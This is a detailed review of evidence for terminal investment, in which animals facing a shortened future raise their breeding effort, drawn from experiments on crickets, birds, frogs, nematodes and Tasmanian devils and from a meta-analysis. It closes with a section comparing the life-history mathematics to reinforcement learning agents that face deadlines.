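An immune challenge is a cleaner test than a live infection, because dead bacteria cannot multiply and wear the animal down, or manipulate its behaviour. Some live parasites do alter their host's behaviour, so even a burst of breeding might benefit the parasite rather than the host. Foo and colleagues report that immune challenges made up as much as 90% of the experiments in the review where Duffield, Bowers and colleagues set out the threshold view.

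Many researchers inject lipopolysaccharide (LPS), a molecule from the outer membrane of certain bacteria. Others use heat-killed bacteria, vaccines or small pieces of nylon. The comparison animals usually get an injection of salt solution, so that both groups are handled the same way. But a needle wound can itself activate the immune system. Duffield, Hampton and colleagues (2020), in *Macronutrient intake and simulated infection threat independently affect life history traits*, therefore classed crickets injected with salt solution as being under a slight threat, and included another group that received no injection.

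High doses make the results harder to interpret because they kill some of the animals, and researchers can measure only the survivors, which may not be typical. In *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment*, the experiment on Pacific field crickets, 16 of the 50 males given the most LPS died before the mating tests, compared with none of the 47 injected with plain salt solution. The highest dose in the 2020 experiment, on decorated crickets, at least doubled mortality. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the males most inclined to call hard may have died first, which would hide terminal investment at high doses. The deaths could also exaggerate it, because heavier Pacific field crickets were less likely to die, and unusually robust survivors might call more for that reason alone.

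### Animals that bred harder

The best-known experiment used house sparrows. In *Terminal Investment Induced by Immune Challenge and Fitness Traits*, Bonneaud, Mazuc and colleagues (2004) caught wild females just after they had completed their first clutch. They injected each bird with either a vaccine against Newcastle disease or salt solution, then took all her eggs away so that she could lay again or give up. Vaccinated females were more likely to lay again than the others, and they changed their clutch size more between the first attempt and the second. Foo and colleagues summarise the results for chicks as heavier and larger nestlings, but the effect on weight depended on the mother's own weight, and the effect on leg length depended on the chick's age.

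Birds can also respond before they have laid any eggs. In *Immune challenge induces terminal investment at an early breeding stage*, female zebra finches given a tetanus vaccine laid clutches that were 17% larger and 20% heavier in total than those of control females.

In males, the response often appears in courtship. Velando, Beamonte-Barrientos and Torres (2014), in *Enhanced male coloration after immune challenge increases reproductive potential*, vaccinated male blue-footed boobies, a long-lived seabird. On average, these males put more into their sexual signals and lost more weight than controls did, and their mates laid earlier. *Lie to me to lay with me* describes an experiment in which female mealworm beetles preferred males with nylon implants, even though those males mounted a weaker immune response to the nylon. Both cases involve a shift of resources from maintaining the body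 to breeding, which Gulyas and Powell require for a response to count as terminal investment. However, a lighter booby may regain the weight, so neither result establishes that the males bred less later.

Other experiments found no such shift. *Immunity for nothing and the eggs for free* reports no terminal investment in female Texas field crickets, and no drop in their reproduction from mounting an immune response.

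### Old animals and young ones

The breeding success of male blue-footed boobies rises and then declines with age. To test the effect of age, researchers injected mature and old males with LPS before their mates laid eggs. Reproductive success fell in the mature males but rose by 98% in the old males, which had more hatchlings and more fledglings. Old males raise few chicks to begin with, so a near-doubling may not mean many more.

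The decorated crickets described earlier showed the same contrast between old and young males. The experiment on Pacific field crickets tested for it in more traits. It began with 90 young males, 10 days into adulthood, and 108 old males, 20 days into adulthood, which is about three-quarters of the average adult lifespan in the laboratory. Each male that lived long enough received one of four injections, ranging from plain salt solution to 1% LPS.

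Old males produced spermatophores (packets of sperm) about a tenth heavier than those of young males, but dose did not affect their weight. Only two of 17 measures of calling, mating and offspring showed the joint effect of age and dose that the threshold view predicts. Young males on the weakest dose made fewer calls in their first bout of calling than young controls did. Old males on the weakest or strongest dose had more bouts than old controls, but those on the middle dose did not. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would be expected to produce about one joint effect in 17 tests.

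The experiment was not a strong refutation either, because some comparisons involved only seven to 12 males per group. It is also uncertain whether old males made more effort overall. They left longer pauses between bouts of calling, so they may have moved effort from courtship to sperm. Their heavier spermatophores did not lead to more eggs or hatchlings over the eight days when the researchers collected eggs.

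Burying beetles show why age should not be treated as a simple measure of an animal's remaining future. Injected females produced heavier broods at every age, but Cotter, Ward and Kilner (2011), in *Age-specific reproductive investment in female burying beetles*, found lower absolute investment in older females. They attribute this to bodily decline. They argue that a beetle's investment depends on several internal cues, and that the mix of cues at a given age can produce very different patterns of investment.

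Tree swallows contradicted the prediction. In preliminary results from *Consequences of immunosenescence in the wild*, older females injected with LPS lost more weight than younger ones and visited their nests less. The injection may have made the older birds feel worse. If so, the same dose was a greater threat to them, and they also had less of their lives left, so the experiment cannot show how much each factor affected their behaviour.

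### Dose, diet and workload

A poor diet might also bring an animal closer to the threshold. To test this, Duffield and colleagues fed male decorated crickets one of two foods with equal calories for three weeks. One was rich in carbohydrate, which favours calling, and the other was rich in protein, which favours one form of immune defence. They then injected some males with roughly a thousand, a hundred thousand or a million dead bacteria and recorded the calls of 391 survivors over two nights. They expected males on the carbohydrate diet to switch to terminal investment at a lower dose.

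Diet did not change how males responded to the injections. This does not fit well with the threshold view, because nearly 30% of males on the protein diet died during the three weeks of feeding, compared with less than 14% on the other diet. On that view, males with such poor prospects should have switched sooner, regardless of how their diet affected their immune system.

The response also varied oddly with dose. At the lowest dose, fewer males called than in the uninjected group, but those that did spent more time calling. At the two higher doses, males behaved much like uninjected ones. In the earlier experiment on age, which used the same doses, males as old as these had increased their calling at moderate and high doses. Deaths may explain the lack of response at the highest dose, but they are a weaker explanation at the middle dose.

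Andreasson, Nord and colleagues (2025), in *Current reproductive effort shapes the response to infection in a passerine bird*, varied parents' workload by adding five nestlings to about half of 39 blue tit nests in southern Sweden. This raised the average brood in those nests from roughly 10 to 15. When the nestlings were 10 days old, the researchers injected each mother with either LPS or salt solution. Four days later, they measured the chicks in the 30 nests where both parents were still feeding them.

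| Brood | Wing length, mother given salt solution | Wing length, mother given LPS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.5 mm | 42.2 mm |
| Enlarged | 40.0 mm | 43.1 mm |

Challenging mothers with LPS made no difference to chicks in normal broods. In enlarged broods, the chicks of challenged mothers had wings 3 mm longer than those of unchallenged mothers, and in several bird species longer wings improve a fledgling's chance of survival. Challenged females with normal broods developed a fever, while those with enlarged broods were at first unusually cool. Four days later, the females with enlarged broods had half as much haptoglobin, a protein that helps to fight infection, in their blood. Andreasson and colleagues conclude that the challenge and the extra work together shifted the mother's resources from defence to her chicks, and that neither was enough by itself.

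The result would fit a threshold that takes two burdens to cross, but the only evidence of greater effort is chick wing length in a small number of nests. Chick weight did not reliably differ. The challenged mothers made no more feeding visits on the day of the injection, and the experiment did not measure feeding over the following days, when the extra growth presumably took place.

### The average across 54 species

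Foo and colleagues combined experiments of this kind from 96 papers, covering 54 species of crustaceans, insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Each analysis used data from between 11,270 and 12,873 animals. The researchers registered their methods in advance, searched for unpublished theses as well as journal articles, and excluded experiments that used live infections, domesticated animals or standard laboratory strains.

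They compared groups with the log response ratio, or lnRR:

lnRR = ln(average in challenged animals ÷ average in controls)

An lnRR of zero means no difference, and a positive value means that challenged animals invested more. Raising e to the power of lnRR gives the ordinary ratio. The overall lnRR was −0.05, and e^−0.05 is 0.95, so challenged animals invested about 5% less than controls. The 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.01, or from 10% less to 1% more. The true average could well be zero, but a general increase of even a few per cent would fit these data poorly.

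| Results included | lnRR | Difference from controls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.05 | 5% lower | 10% lower to 1% higher |
| Old animals | 0.167 | 18% higher | 7% lower to 50% higher |
| Young animals | −0.066 | 6% lower | 13% lower to 1% higher |
| Mixed or unclear ages | −0.043 | 4% lower | 10% lower to 2% higher |
| Behaviour, such as courtship and feeding young | 0.019 | 2% higher | 8% lower to 13% higher |
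| Offspring size and success | −0.015 | 1% lower | 9% lower to 7% higher |
| Reproductive output, such as number of eggs | −0.097 | 9% lower | 15% to 3% lower |

The estimate for old animals is consistent with terminal investment, but its interval includes zero, so it does not establish that old animals increase their effort. There is stronger evidence that old and young animals respond differently. The difference between their estimates was 0.22, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.40, so the ratio of effort in challenged animals to effort in controls was about 25% higher among the old. Part of that difference comes from young animals reducing their effort when challenged.

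The contrast between old and young animals is based on only 33 results from old animals, out of 506 in total, and most of those 33 seem to have come from insects. Foo and colleagues could not test the effect of age in birds, because so many of the experiments used young adults. When they repeated the whole analysis with Hedges' *d*, which measures the difference between groups relative to the spread within them, old animals still responded more positively than young ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

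A second prediction about remaining future was that short-lived species would show more terminal investment than long-lived ones, because they have less to protect. Foo and colleagues found no such trend across lifespans from 14 days to more than 13,000 days.

About 97% of the variation in the experiments' results reflected real differences rather than sampling error. More than half of the variation lay between papers and about a third between individual results, while differences between species contributed almost nothing. Age alone explained about 4% of the variation. Dose might explain much more, and it matters most to the threshold view, but Foo and colleagues did not test it and recommend that future work do so.

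They found no sign of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. This bias usually leads small studies to report larger effects than big ones, but that pattern was absent here. The size of the effect was also not clearly related to the year of publication or the prestige of the journal. Among birds, however, experiments in which the observers did not know which animals had received the challenge gave results about 16% lower than the rest. Some of the apparent terminal investment in birds may therefore have come from observers' expectations.

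### Counting results and averaging them

Duffield, Bowers and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in their review, largely because most of the studies in it reported statistically significant support. Counting significant results in this way, known as vote-counting, ignores the size of each effect and the precision of the estimate. It treats a significant rise of 3% as support and a non-significant fall of 10% only as a lack of support.

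Vote-counting is especially risky when researchers measure many traits. If an injection has no effect on any of 17 independent traits, there is still about a 35% chance that at least one will show a significant increase at the 5% level. A reviewer who counts an increase in any trait as terminal investment will therefore often find it where there is none.

An average can also hide opposite responses. If half the animals cut their effort by 20% and the other half raise it by 25%, the average lnRR is zero, although every animal has responded. The near-zero average that Foo and colleagues found is therefore evidence against the claim that threatened animals generally breed harder, but not against the claim that animals with little chance of breeding again do. Because so few of the results came from old animals, the average mostly reflects animals that should show restraint under the threshold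 view.

Foo and colleagues predicted that a threat would make animals' efforts more varied. They tested this using the coefficient of variation, a group's spread divided by its average. It was about 11% higher in challenged groups, with an interval from just above zero to about 23%. The increase was larger in long-lived species, whose members may differ more in how much future they have to protect.

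This is weaker support than it appears. A fall in the average raises the coefficient even if the spread stays the same, and a 5% fall would produce nearly half of the 11% increase. When Foo and colleagues analysed the spread directly and allowed for the average, the increase was no longer significant. They had also predicted that mixed-age groups would diverge most, but those groups showed the smallest increase, about 6%, compared with 19% for young animals and 25% for old ones, though the estimates are too rough to rank with confidence. An injection that makes some animals feel much worse than others would also increase variation, even if none of them adopted a strategy.

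### Effort that rises while output falls

The clearest single result in the meta-analysis is the 9% drop in reproductive output. This drop does not necessarily reflect restraint, because an immune response uses up resources even when there is no live pathogen to fight. Suppose a healthy bird has 100 units of energy and spends 25 on its brood, while a challenged bird has only 60 left after its immune response and spends 21. The challenged bird spends a larger share of its available energy on its brood, 35% rather than 25%, but its chicks get 16% less.

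Output can also hold steady when effort falls sharply. Martínez-Flores, Montoya and Torres (2024), in *An immune challenge induces a decline in parental effort*, injected one parent in each of 61 pairs of brown boobies, relatives of the blue-footed species, during incubation. In 41 pairs the injection contained LPS. After hatching, parents given LPS preened their chick and answered its begging with food about half as often as control parents. Their mates fed the chick more, and it grew normally, so weighing the chicks alone would not have revealed the treated parents' strong restraint.

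The same problem affects experiments that seem to favour terminal investment. The experiment on boobies of different ages measured the number of young, which also depended on the females. *Does sickness boost bird reproductive success*, the British Ornithologists' Union summary of the 2026 flycatcher experiment, reports that females injected with LPS late in incubation took shorter but more frequent turns on the eggs. They kept the eggs at a steady temperature, and a larger proportion of their chicks fledged. The summary presents this as strong support for terminal investment, but fledging success is a measure of output, and the new incubation pattern is not obviously harder work than the old one.

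The behavioural results give little reason to believe that the fall in output hides a general rise in effort. Behaviour should be a better guide to effort than the number of eggs, and across species it was only 2% higher in challenged animals. The interval runs from 8% lower to 13% higher, so a modest rise is possible. The difference between behaviour and output was statistically significant, so the choice of measure matters.

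A stricter test would follow the animals afterwards to see whether breeding harder harmed them later. The cricket experiments partly did this. Duffield and colleagues tracked 211 decorated crickets after the recordings and found that survival did not depend on the dose, even though, among the males that called, those on the lowest dose had called for longer. The dose also had no effect on how long the surviving male Pacific field crickets lived.

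## Ageing, real disease and other signs that death is near

An immune challenge imitates only one of the cues an animal could use to detect that it has less time left to live. Wild animals have others, including their own age, a live infection, cold and an approaching storm. (Developers can tell an AI agent how many steps it has left, as a later section describes.) A rise in effort after one of these cues does not prove that the cue caused it. An animal that always works hardest in its third year may be following an evolved schedule, and it might work just as hard if its prospects improved.

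### Age

A rise in breeding effort with age is hard to measure in the wild because old animals, besides having less time left, have more experience of breeding. Their bodies may also be failing, which can hide greater effort. In the red deer that Clutton-Brock studied on the Scottish island of Rum, older mothers had fewer and lighter calves than expected for their own weight, yet suckled them for longer at a time.

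Average breeding success can rise with age even if no animal changes its behaviour, because the animals that survive to old age may be the ones that always raised more young. Suppose that half the birds in a colony always raise one chick a year and the other half always raise two. If all the birds that raise one chick die by the age of ten, the average rises from 1.5 chicks to 2. Biologists call this selective disappearance.

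Experiments on burying beetles avoid most of these problems. The beetles breed on the carcass of a small animal, which feeds both the parents and their larvae, so researchers can measure how a mother divides it. *Cost of Reproduction, Resource Quality, and Terminal Investment in a Burying Beetle* (Creighton, Heflin and Belk, 2009) compared females that first bred at 28 days old with females that first bred at 65 days. The older females had larger broods, gained less weight and left a greater share of the carcass to their young. Experience cannot explain this, since neither group had bred before. Some weak females may have died before day 65, leaving a stronger sample, but unusually strong mothers should have gained more weight as well as raising more young, not less.

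Creighton and colleagues also measured how producing more young affects a female's survival and later reproduction. They gave some females a 30-gram mouse carcass and then replaced it with a 20-gram one, so that the females produced more young than they would have on the smaller carcass alone. These females died sooner than the controls and had fewer young later.

*Effects of male age and experience on bi-parental reproductive output and allocation* reports that male beetles that had bred before produced smaller broods than virgins did. Comparing old, experienced males with young, inexperienced ones could therefore miss a rise in effort with age. The researchers also measured weight, and found that young males gained weight during breeding while older males lost it.

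The response to age also depends on carcass size. Two other species showed terminal investment on the carcass sizes that suited them best and restraint on the others, according to *Reproductive allocation in Nicrophorus maliger and Nicrophorus guttula*. This fits the earlier point that an animal should make its greatest effort only when extra effort still adds young.

### The last attempt of an albatross

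To study long-lived animals, researchers need records of the same individuals over many years. In *Contrasting drivers of reproductive ageing in albatrosses*, Froy, Lewis and colleagues (2017) used nearly 40 years of records of three species on Bird Island, South Georgia. An albatross lays one egg per breeding attempt, so each attempt either produces a fledgling or fails. The researchers separated changes within each bird's life from differences between birds that died early and birds that died late, then tested whether a bird's final attempt departed from the trend with age.

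In grey-headed and wandering albatrosses, breeding success fell as birds approached death but rose at the last attempt. The odds of success at that attempt were about 2.2 times higher than the trend implied for male grey-headed albatrosses and 2.8 times higher for females, compared with 1.7 and 2.0 times higher for male and female wandering albatrosses. The rise offset roughly five to ten years of decline, depending on species and sex. Black-browed albatrosses showed no detectable rise, although the difference between species was not statistically significant.

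Selective disappearance of weak birds cannot explain the rise, because good breeders among grey-headed albatrosses tended to die younger, the reverse of what most such studies find. Neither a change of partner nor the outcome of the previous attempt explained it.

Researchers can identify a last attempt only in hindsight, which is a problem if raising a chick makes a parent more likely to die, because successful attempts will then more often be the last. The breeding calendar can have the same effect. A grey-headed albatross that fails can try again the next year, but one that succeeds usually skips a season, so it must survive longer to reach its next attempt. Suppose that every attempt has a 40% chance of success, and that the chance of dying before the next one is 5% after a failure and 10% after a success. Out of 1,000 attempts, 40 successes and 30 failures would be the birds' last. The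 success rate at final attempts would be 57%, even though no bird had tried harder. With these invented death rates, the odds of success at final attempts rise by about as much as they do in male grey-headed albatrosses.

The timing of breeding does not explain the rise in wandering albatrosses. They take a year to raise a chick, so successful parents have already survived most of the extra time. In *Age-related variation in reproductive traits in the wandering albatross*, Froy, Phillips and colleagues (2013) found that a measure of parental investment also rose at the final attempt. This is better evidence of effort than fledging success is, but the extra effort might have caused the birds' deaths rather than been a response to approaching death. Froy and colleagues accept that either terminal investment or a high cost of reproduction would fit the data. They also call a late improvement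 extremely unusual among wild animals, which more often do worse at their last attempt.

To answer the question, researchers would have to alter the survival prospects of randomly chosen birds, or find a sign of coming death that they can measure before the breeding season and check whether breeding effort varies with it. More years of records would not be enough.

### Live infection

In 1981, Minchella and LoVerde reported that freshwater snails exposed to a blood fluke (a parasitic flatworm) laid more eggs than unexposed snails, even when they did not become infected. The uninfected snails had no living fluke in them to manipulate their behaviour, which makes it much more likely that laying extra eggs before a parasite castrates them is the snails' own response.

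Research on frogs has not yet included such a clear comparison. The chytrid fungus, which infects amphibians' skin, has contributed to declines in more than 500 species and the extinction of more than 90. Australia's alpine tree frog has disappeared from over 80% of its range, but it persists at some sites because many young frogs replace the adults that die each year. In *Amphibians with infectious disease increase their reproductive effort* (2016), Brannelly, Webb and colleagues infected this species and another endangered frog in the laboratory and found that both produced more eggs and sperm.

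In *Devastating disease can cause increased breeding effort and success*, Brannelly, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied many traits in male alpine tree frogs. They infected randomly chosen males in the laboratory and compared naturally infected and uninfected males in the field.

| Trait | Setting | Infected males compared with uninfected males |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow-orange colour of the throat | Laboratory | 3.8% higher |
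| Yellow-orange colour of the throat | Field | No clear difference |
| Ultraviolet colour of the throat | Laboratory | 14.8% lower |
| Ultraviolet colour of the throat | Field | 14.6% higher |
| Volume of fluid containing sperm | Laboratory | 65% higher |
| Number of sperm | Laboratory | No clear difference |
| Share of sperm alive | Laboratory | 89% against 79% |
| Calls | Field | No clear difference |
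| Mating or fathering eggs | Field | 31% more likely (p = 0.08) |

The laboratory results deserve more weight than the field results. Males that breed a lot may also catch the fungus more often, so the infected males in the field could have been breeding more even before infection. Infecting males at random in the laboratory rules out that explanation. The colour of the back and belly did not change in the laboratory, so the change in throat colour was probably not caused by general skin damage.

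Even so, the pattern is less consistent than terminal investment would predict. Different colours increased in the laboratory and in the field, and ultraviolet colour increased in one but decreased in the other. Sperm survival was best two weeks after infection, but the advantage had gone by the sixth week, when the frogs were closer to death. Brannelly and colleagues suggest that the frogs could not keep it up, which is plausible but was proposed after the results were known. The increase in mating, the only direct sign of greater success, is not significant at the usual 5% level and is based on just 38 breeding records among 451 captures.

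Results from other frogs are mixed too. *Amphibian Chytrid Fungus Infection Influences Calling Investment in Male Brown Toadlets* found that infected wild males produced calls with about 11% more pulses, but this is a correlation. *Interaction between temperature and sublethal infection with the amphibian chytrid fungus* found that males' testes were still small five months after they had cleared the infection. *Analysis of Reproductive Strategies and Immunological Interactions* found no significant effect of infection on sperm in Japanese tree frogs, which resist the fungus. The theory would predict this for a species in little danger, but a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

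None of these experiments tested whether the frogs that invested most also died soonest. Gulyas and Powell wrote in their 2019 review that it was still unclear whether the frogs' response benefits them or is a side effect of the disease. Exposing frogs to dead fungus would help separate these explanations, much as the exposed but uninfected snails did.

### Cold and falling air pressure

The clearest evidence that investment in offspring can kill the parent comes from *C. elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long. In *Cold shock induces a terminal investment reproductive response in C. elegans*, Gulyas and Powell (2022) kept young adults at 2°C for four hours and then returned them to 20°C. Over the next 18 hours, fat moved from the worms' intestines to their eggs. About 30% of the worms died within four days. The shocked worms carried fewer embryos than unshocked worms, but the proportion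 of embryos rich in fat was twice as high.

Gulyas and Powell then blocked the transfer of fat in several ways. Mutants that lacked a temperature sensor kept their fat, and all survived. Mutants that lacked either of two yolk proteins, which carry fat to the eggs, also survived well. Sterile worms, which had no eggs to supply, neither lost their fat nor died. The cold itself therefore did not kill most of the normal worms. The investment did benefit the offspring. When the researchers chilled embryos for 24 hours, slightly more hatched if their parents had been through a cold shock. Most of this advantage disappeared in the mutants without the yolk proteins.

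Neither selective disappearance nor experience can explain the result, because the researchers chose which worms to chill and which genes to disable. Starvation did not produce the same loss of fat. The worms clearly show the trade-off that Gulyas and Powell require for terminal investment, since the parents die because of what they give to their offspring.

The evidence is weakest for their other condition, a high likelihood of death, because a worm that could survive the cold by keeping its fat was not about to die. Gulyas and Powell doubt that the worms respond to damage that signals imminent death. They think a cold spell more likely signals winter, when later offspring would have little chance of surviving. If so, residual reproductive value (V) falls because of the offspring's poor prospects, even though the parent could have lived on. The algebra is the same, since a fall in V favours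 reproductive effort whatever causes it, but the worms would be responding to a cue about their offspring's survival rather than their own death.

One parasitoid wasp responds to a sign of danger that is itself harmless. In *Life expectancy and reproduction* (1993), Roitberg and colleagues studied this wasp, which lays its eggs inside fruit fly larvae. Only one wasp can develop in each larva, so an egg laid in an occupied larva usually fails. A female with plenty of time should therefore keep looking for an empty one. When the air pressure fell, as it does before a storm that could kill a small insect, females became more willing to use occupied larvae.

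Infection and bodily decline cannot explain why the wasps change which larvae they accept, and agitation alone is unlikely to. But a storm might end the day's search without killing the wasp, and that would be reason enough for it to become less selective. Accepting a poor host also need not shorten the wasp's life, so the behaviour is consistent with having little time left but does not clearly meet the stricter definition of terminal investment.

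### Tasmanian devils and a lasting rise in adult deaths

A contagious facial cancer has afflicted Tasmanian devils since the 1990s and reduced some populations by more than 80%. Devils rarely catch it before they are about 14 months old, so it kills adults and largely spares the young. Unlike a danger that strikes every age equally, one that mainly kills adults favours early breeding even if the population keeps shrinking. In the earlier example of birds with a 0.4 chance of surviving their first year, lowering an adult's chance of surviving if it doesn't breed from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the best effort from 25% to 44%.

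As predicted, the devils began to mature earlier. Before the disease arrived, nearly all females first bred at the age of two. In *Life-history change in disease-ravaged Tasmanian devil populations*, Jones, Cockburn and colleagues (2008) compared five populations before and after its arrival and found a 16-fold increase in the proportion of animals that matured early.

The change could be a flexible response, or it could be evolution if females with genes for late breeding die before they have any young. Strickland, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Life-history trade-offs and reproductive strategies in Tasmanian devils following disease-induced population decline*, followed one population from 2003 to 2021. About 40% of one-year-old females bred, with no clear upward trend. Continued selection should have pushed the figure up, so the researchers lean towards flexibility. They also note that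 evolution may be limited because one-year-olds usually give birth around May, two or three months later than older females, and their daughters may be too small to breed by the following May.

When most of the adult devils die, the survivors have more to eat, and their earlier breeding may be a flexible response to that extra food. *Isotopic niche variation in Tasmanian devils Sarcophilus harrisii* attributes the earlier breeding to faster growth in young devils, probably because they had fewer competitors. *Demography, disease and the devil* adds that a female must reach a critical size in her first year to breed early, and Strickland and colleagues found that heavier females of any age were more likely to breed. Jones also favours this explanation, according to Discover.

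The food explanation is the stronger one at present. If devils responded to the threat itself, a female's own infection might change her chance of breeding. Strickland and colleagues found no sign that it did, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Extra food would also help explain the larger litters that *The ecology and evolution of wildlife cancers* reports in diseased populations. To separate the effects of food and danger, researchers could give extra food to young devils in a healthy population. If as many of them bred at one year old as in diseased populations, the disease would matter mainly because it removes competitors.

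### Built-in endings

Jones and colleagues describe the devils as shifting towards breeding only once, since most now die after one season. The devils still differ from animals such as Pacific salmon, whose single breeding season is part of the life cycle, because a devil that escapes the cancer can breed again. A male antechinus, a mouse-sized relative of the devil, dies after his first mating season even if he avoids disease and predators, so he needs no cue that death is near.

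To tell a built-in schedule from a flexible response, researchers have to change an animal's prospects without changing its age. The comparison of beetles at 28 and 65 days shows that older females give more to their young, but a fixed increase with age would look the same as a response to failing prospects. Some evidence supports a fixed increase. The University of Exeter's *Older beetle parents 'less flexible'* describes burying beetles in which younger females adjusted their effort to the size of the carcass, while older ones worked hard whatever its size. A fixed schedule works well as long as age predicts death. If a beetle moved somewhere safer, though, it would wear itself out with much of its life still to come.

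The trigger is flexible in the nematodes, since a young adult that is not chilled keeps its fat and goes on living. Once a chilled worm starts transferring fat to its eggs, it may die from reproducing, much as a salmon does. Some chilled worms regained their colour and recovered, so the outcome was not completely fixed even at that stage.

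## The case that agents trained on reward follow the same rule

Natural selection and reinforcement learning may be structurally alike because both push towards solving the same mathematical problem, how to divide effort between the present and an uncertain future. If so, a shorter future should change the best behaviour in the same way for both.

### One rule for waiting

Tannira and Bettencourt derive their rule for when to stop waiting from the value of a reward, R × G. R is the reward's size when it is collected, and G is the weight given to a reward at that moment, which falls over time. Waiting increases the value as long as R rises by a larger percentage than G falls, so the best time to act is when the two percentage rates are equal. For example, suppose a reward grows from zero by one unit per step and the discount rate is 5% per step. After ten steps, one more step adds about 10%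 to the reward, so the agent should keep waiting. After 20 steps, one more adds about 5%, so the agent should collect.

When the decision is how much of a stock to use now, the rule applies to each small unit of the stock. The owner of an oil field should leave a barrel in the ground if the profit on it is rising faster than the owner's discount rate. An animal should put a unit of energy into growth instead of offspring if the extra offspring it can have later, after discounting, will outnumber those it gives up now.

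Life history theory and reinforcement learning differ mainly in where the discount rate comes from. In life history theory, it is the death rate plus the population's growth rate. If these are 20% and 2% a year, each year of delay multiplies the value of an offspring by e^−0.22, or about 0.80. A learning agent with a discount factor of 0.80 per step discounts its rewards by the same proportion for each step of delay.

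The discount factor can also be read as a risk of death. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, restate a result from 1970 showing that an agent that runs forever with a discount factor of 0.9 has the same expected score as one that does not discount but has a 10% chance of stopping after each step. The first agent multiplies a reward ten steps away by 0.35, which is also the second agent's chance of still running to collect it.

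A constant discount factor therefore acts like a constant hazard, which in animals favours steady effort with no late surge. Tannira and Bettencourt do not discuss terminal investment, but their rule applies to it. G drops to zero at a known deadline, so no rate of growth in the reward can justify holding it any longer.

### The Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning usually states the problem as the Bellman equation:

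V(k) = max { F(x) + γ E[V(k′)] }

Here k is the agent's current state, x is its action, F(x) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and k′ is the next state. E means the average over possible next states, and "max" means that the agent picks the action with the largest total. The fitness formula for animals, B(e) + S(e)V, has the same parts.

| Animal model | Bellman equation | Example in an agent |
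|---|---|---|
| Young raised now, B(e) | Immediate reward, F(x) | Distance covered, tests passed |
| Chance of survival, S(e) | Discount factor, γ | Chance that the run continues |
| Young expected after surviving, V | Value of the next state, V(k′) | Reward still to come |
| Bodily reserves and condition | State, k | Battery charge, undamaged parts |

The match between the animal's chance of survival, S(e), and the agent's discount factor, γ, is less close than the others. S(e) falls as the animal works harder, but γ is normally fixed, so effort can reduce an agent's later rewards only by leaving it in a worse state. Damage has a similar effect in the model by McNamara and colleagues.

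Biologists used this mathematics before anyone proposed the comparison with AI agents. In *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019) describe a standard model of a bird that must survive the winter. Each day it chooses where to feed, and the places with the most food also have the most predators. The best choice depends on its energy reserves and how much of the season is left, and modellers find it by working backwards from the last day. Frankenhuis and colleagues point out that the most common reinforcement learning algorithms approximate this calculation for problems too large to solve exactly.

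An agent's reward can even be defined in terms of offspring. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a reward that makes a learning agent maximise its evolutionary fitness. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), one version of the reward is +1 for each birth and −1 for each death, weighted by how closely the newborn or dead agent's genes match the learner's.

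In the equation, a deadline sets the value of everything after it to zero, as the last season did in the animal model. Tannira and Bettencourt give an example without a deadline, in which an agent spends part of a stock at each step and its reward is the logarithm of the amount spent, so returns diminish. If γ is 0.9, the agent should always spend 10% of what it has. If the run must end after n more steps, the best share to spend becomes (1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ).

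| Steps left, including this one | Share of the stock to spend now |
|---|---|
| No deadline | 10% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 1 | 100% |

The share of its remaining stock that an agent spends rises at each step, as the theory predicts, but the amount need not rise. If the stock does not grow, an agent that starts with 100 units and three steps spends 37, then 33, then the remaining 30. This is much like the worn-out animal that did less in its last season while spending everything it had left.

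### What an agent can save or spend

Battery charge is the clearest example of a reserve. *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019), on planning power flows, explains that a plan with a fixed end and no rule about the final charge will almost always leave the battery empty, because any remaining energy could have replaced power from a generator. To avoid this, engineers can require the battery to finish at a set level, such as half full, or add a penalty for any missing charge.

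*Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) takes the second approach for a program that trades stored electricity. It first finds the best policy when leftover energy is worth nothing, then uses the values from that solution as the worth of leftover energy and solves again, repeating until the policy settles. In the terms of the animal model, this raises V at the last step, which nobody can do as cleanly in a bird. The resulting policy no longer forces the battery down to zero at the end.

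Control theorists call the general pattern the turnpike property. The best plans for short and long periods alike spend most of their time near the same steady state and leave it only as the end approaches. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) illustrates this with plans of five to 40 steps, which cluster together in the middle and then move away. The birds whose best effort stayed between 25% and 39% until the final season followed much the same course. According to *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020), plans leave the steady state whenever the conditions at the end do not match those of the steady state.

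The departure can go in either direction, though. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) has one example in which the best plan spends all the available money by the end, and another in which it switches the controls off because holding the system steady is no longer worth the effort. An agent near its end might therefore become more active or less, but according to the theory, an optimal agent would not use resources for benefits that would only arrive after the end.

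Knowledge is a reserve, like the equipment a robot can wear out, but the robot has to build it up. Tannira and Bettencourt treat exploration as an investment, using a choice between a safe option with a known reward and a risky one that might turn out better. For example, the safe option might yield 0.5 each time, while the risky one has a 20% chance of being good. A good one always yields 1, a bad one always yields nothing, and trying it once reveals which it is. That first try yields 0.3 less than the safe option on average, but what the agent learns adds an average of 0.1 to every later choice. Without discounting, the risky option is therefore worth trying only if more than three choices will follow. If fewer will follow, the agent should take the safe option without finding out whether the risky one is good.

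Maintainable code, like the automatic tests in the earlier software example, is a reserve for the agent only if the agent will make later changes itself or its reward depends on them. When scoring stops at the end of the run, the agent gains nothing from tidy code that won't help anyone until next month, even if it is valuable to the programmers who take over.

### Seeing the time remaining

An agent can follow this rule only if it has information about how near the end is. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compares agents that receive the remaining time as an input with agents that do not. In its simplest task, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump to a second state for a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state, and it receives a reward of −1 for every further step there. With a limit of a hundred steps, the best policy is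 to stay for 99 and jump on the last. An agent without the time input cannot learn this policy, and the best it can do is never jump.

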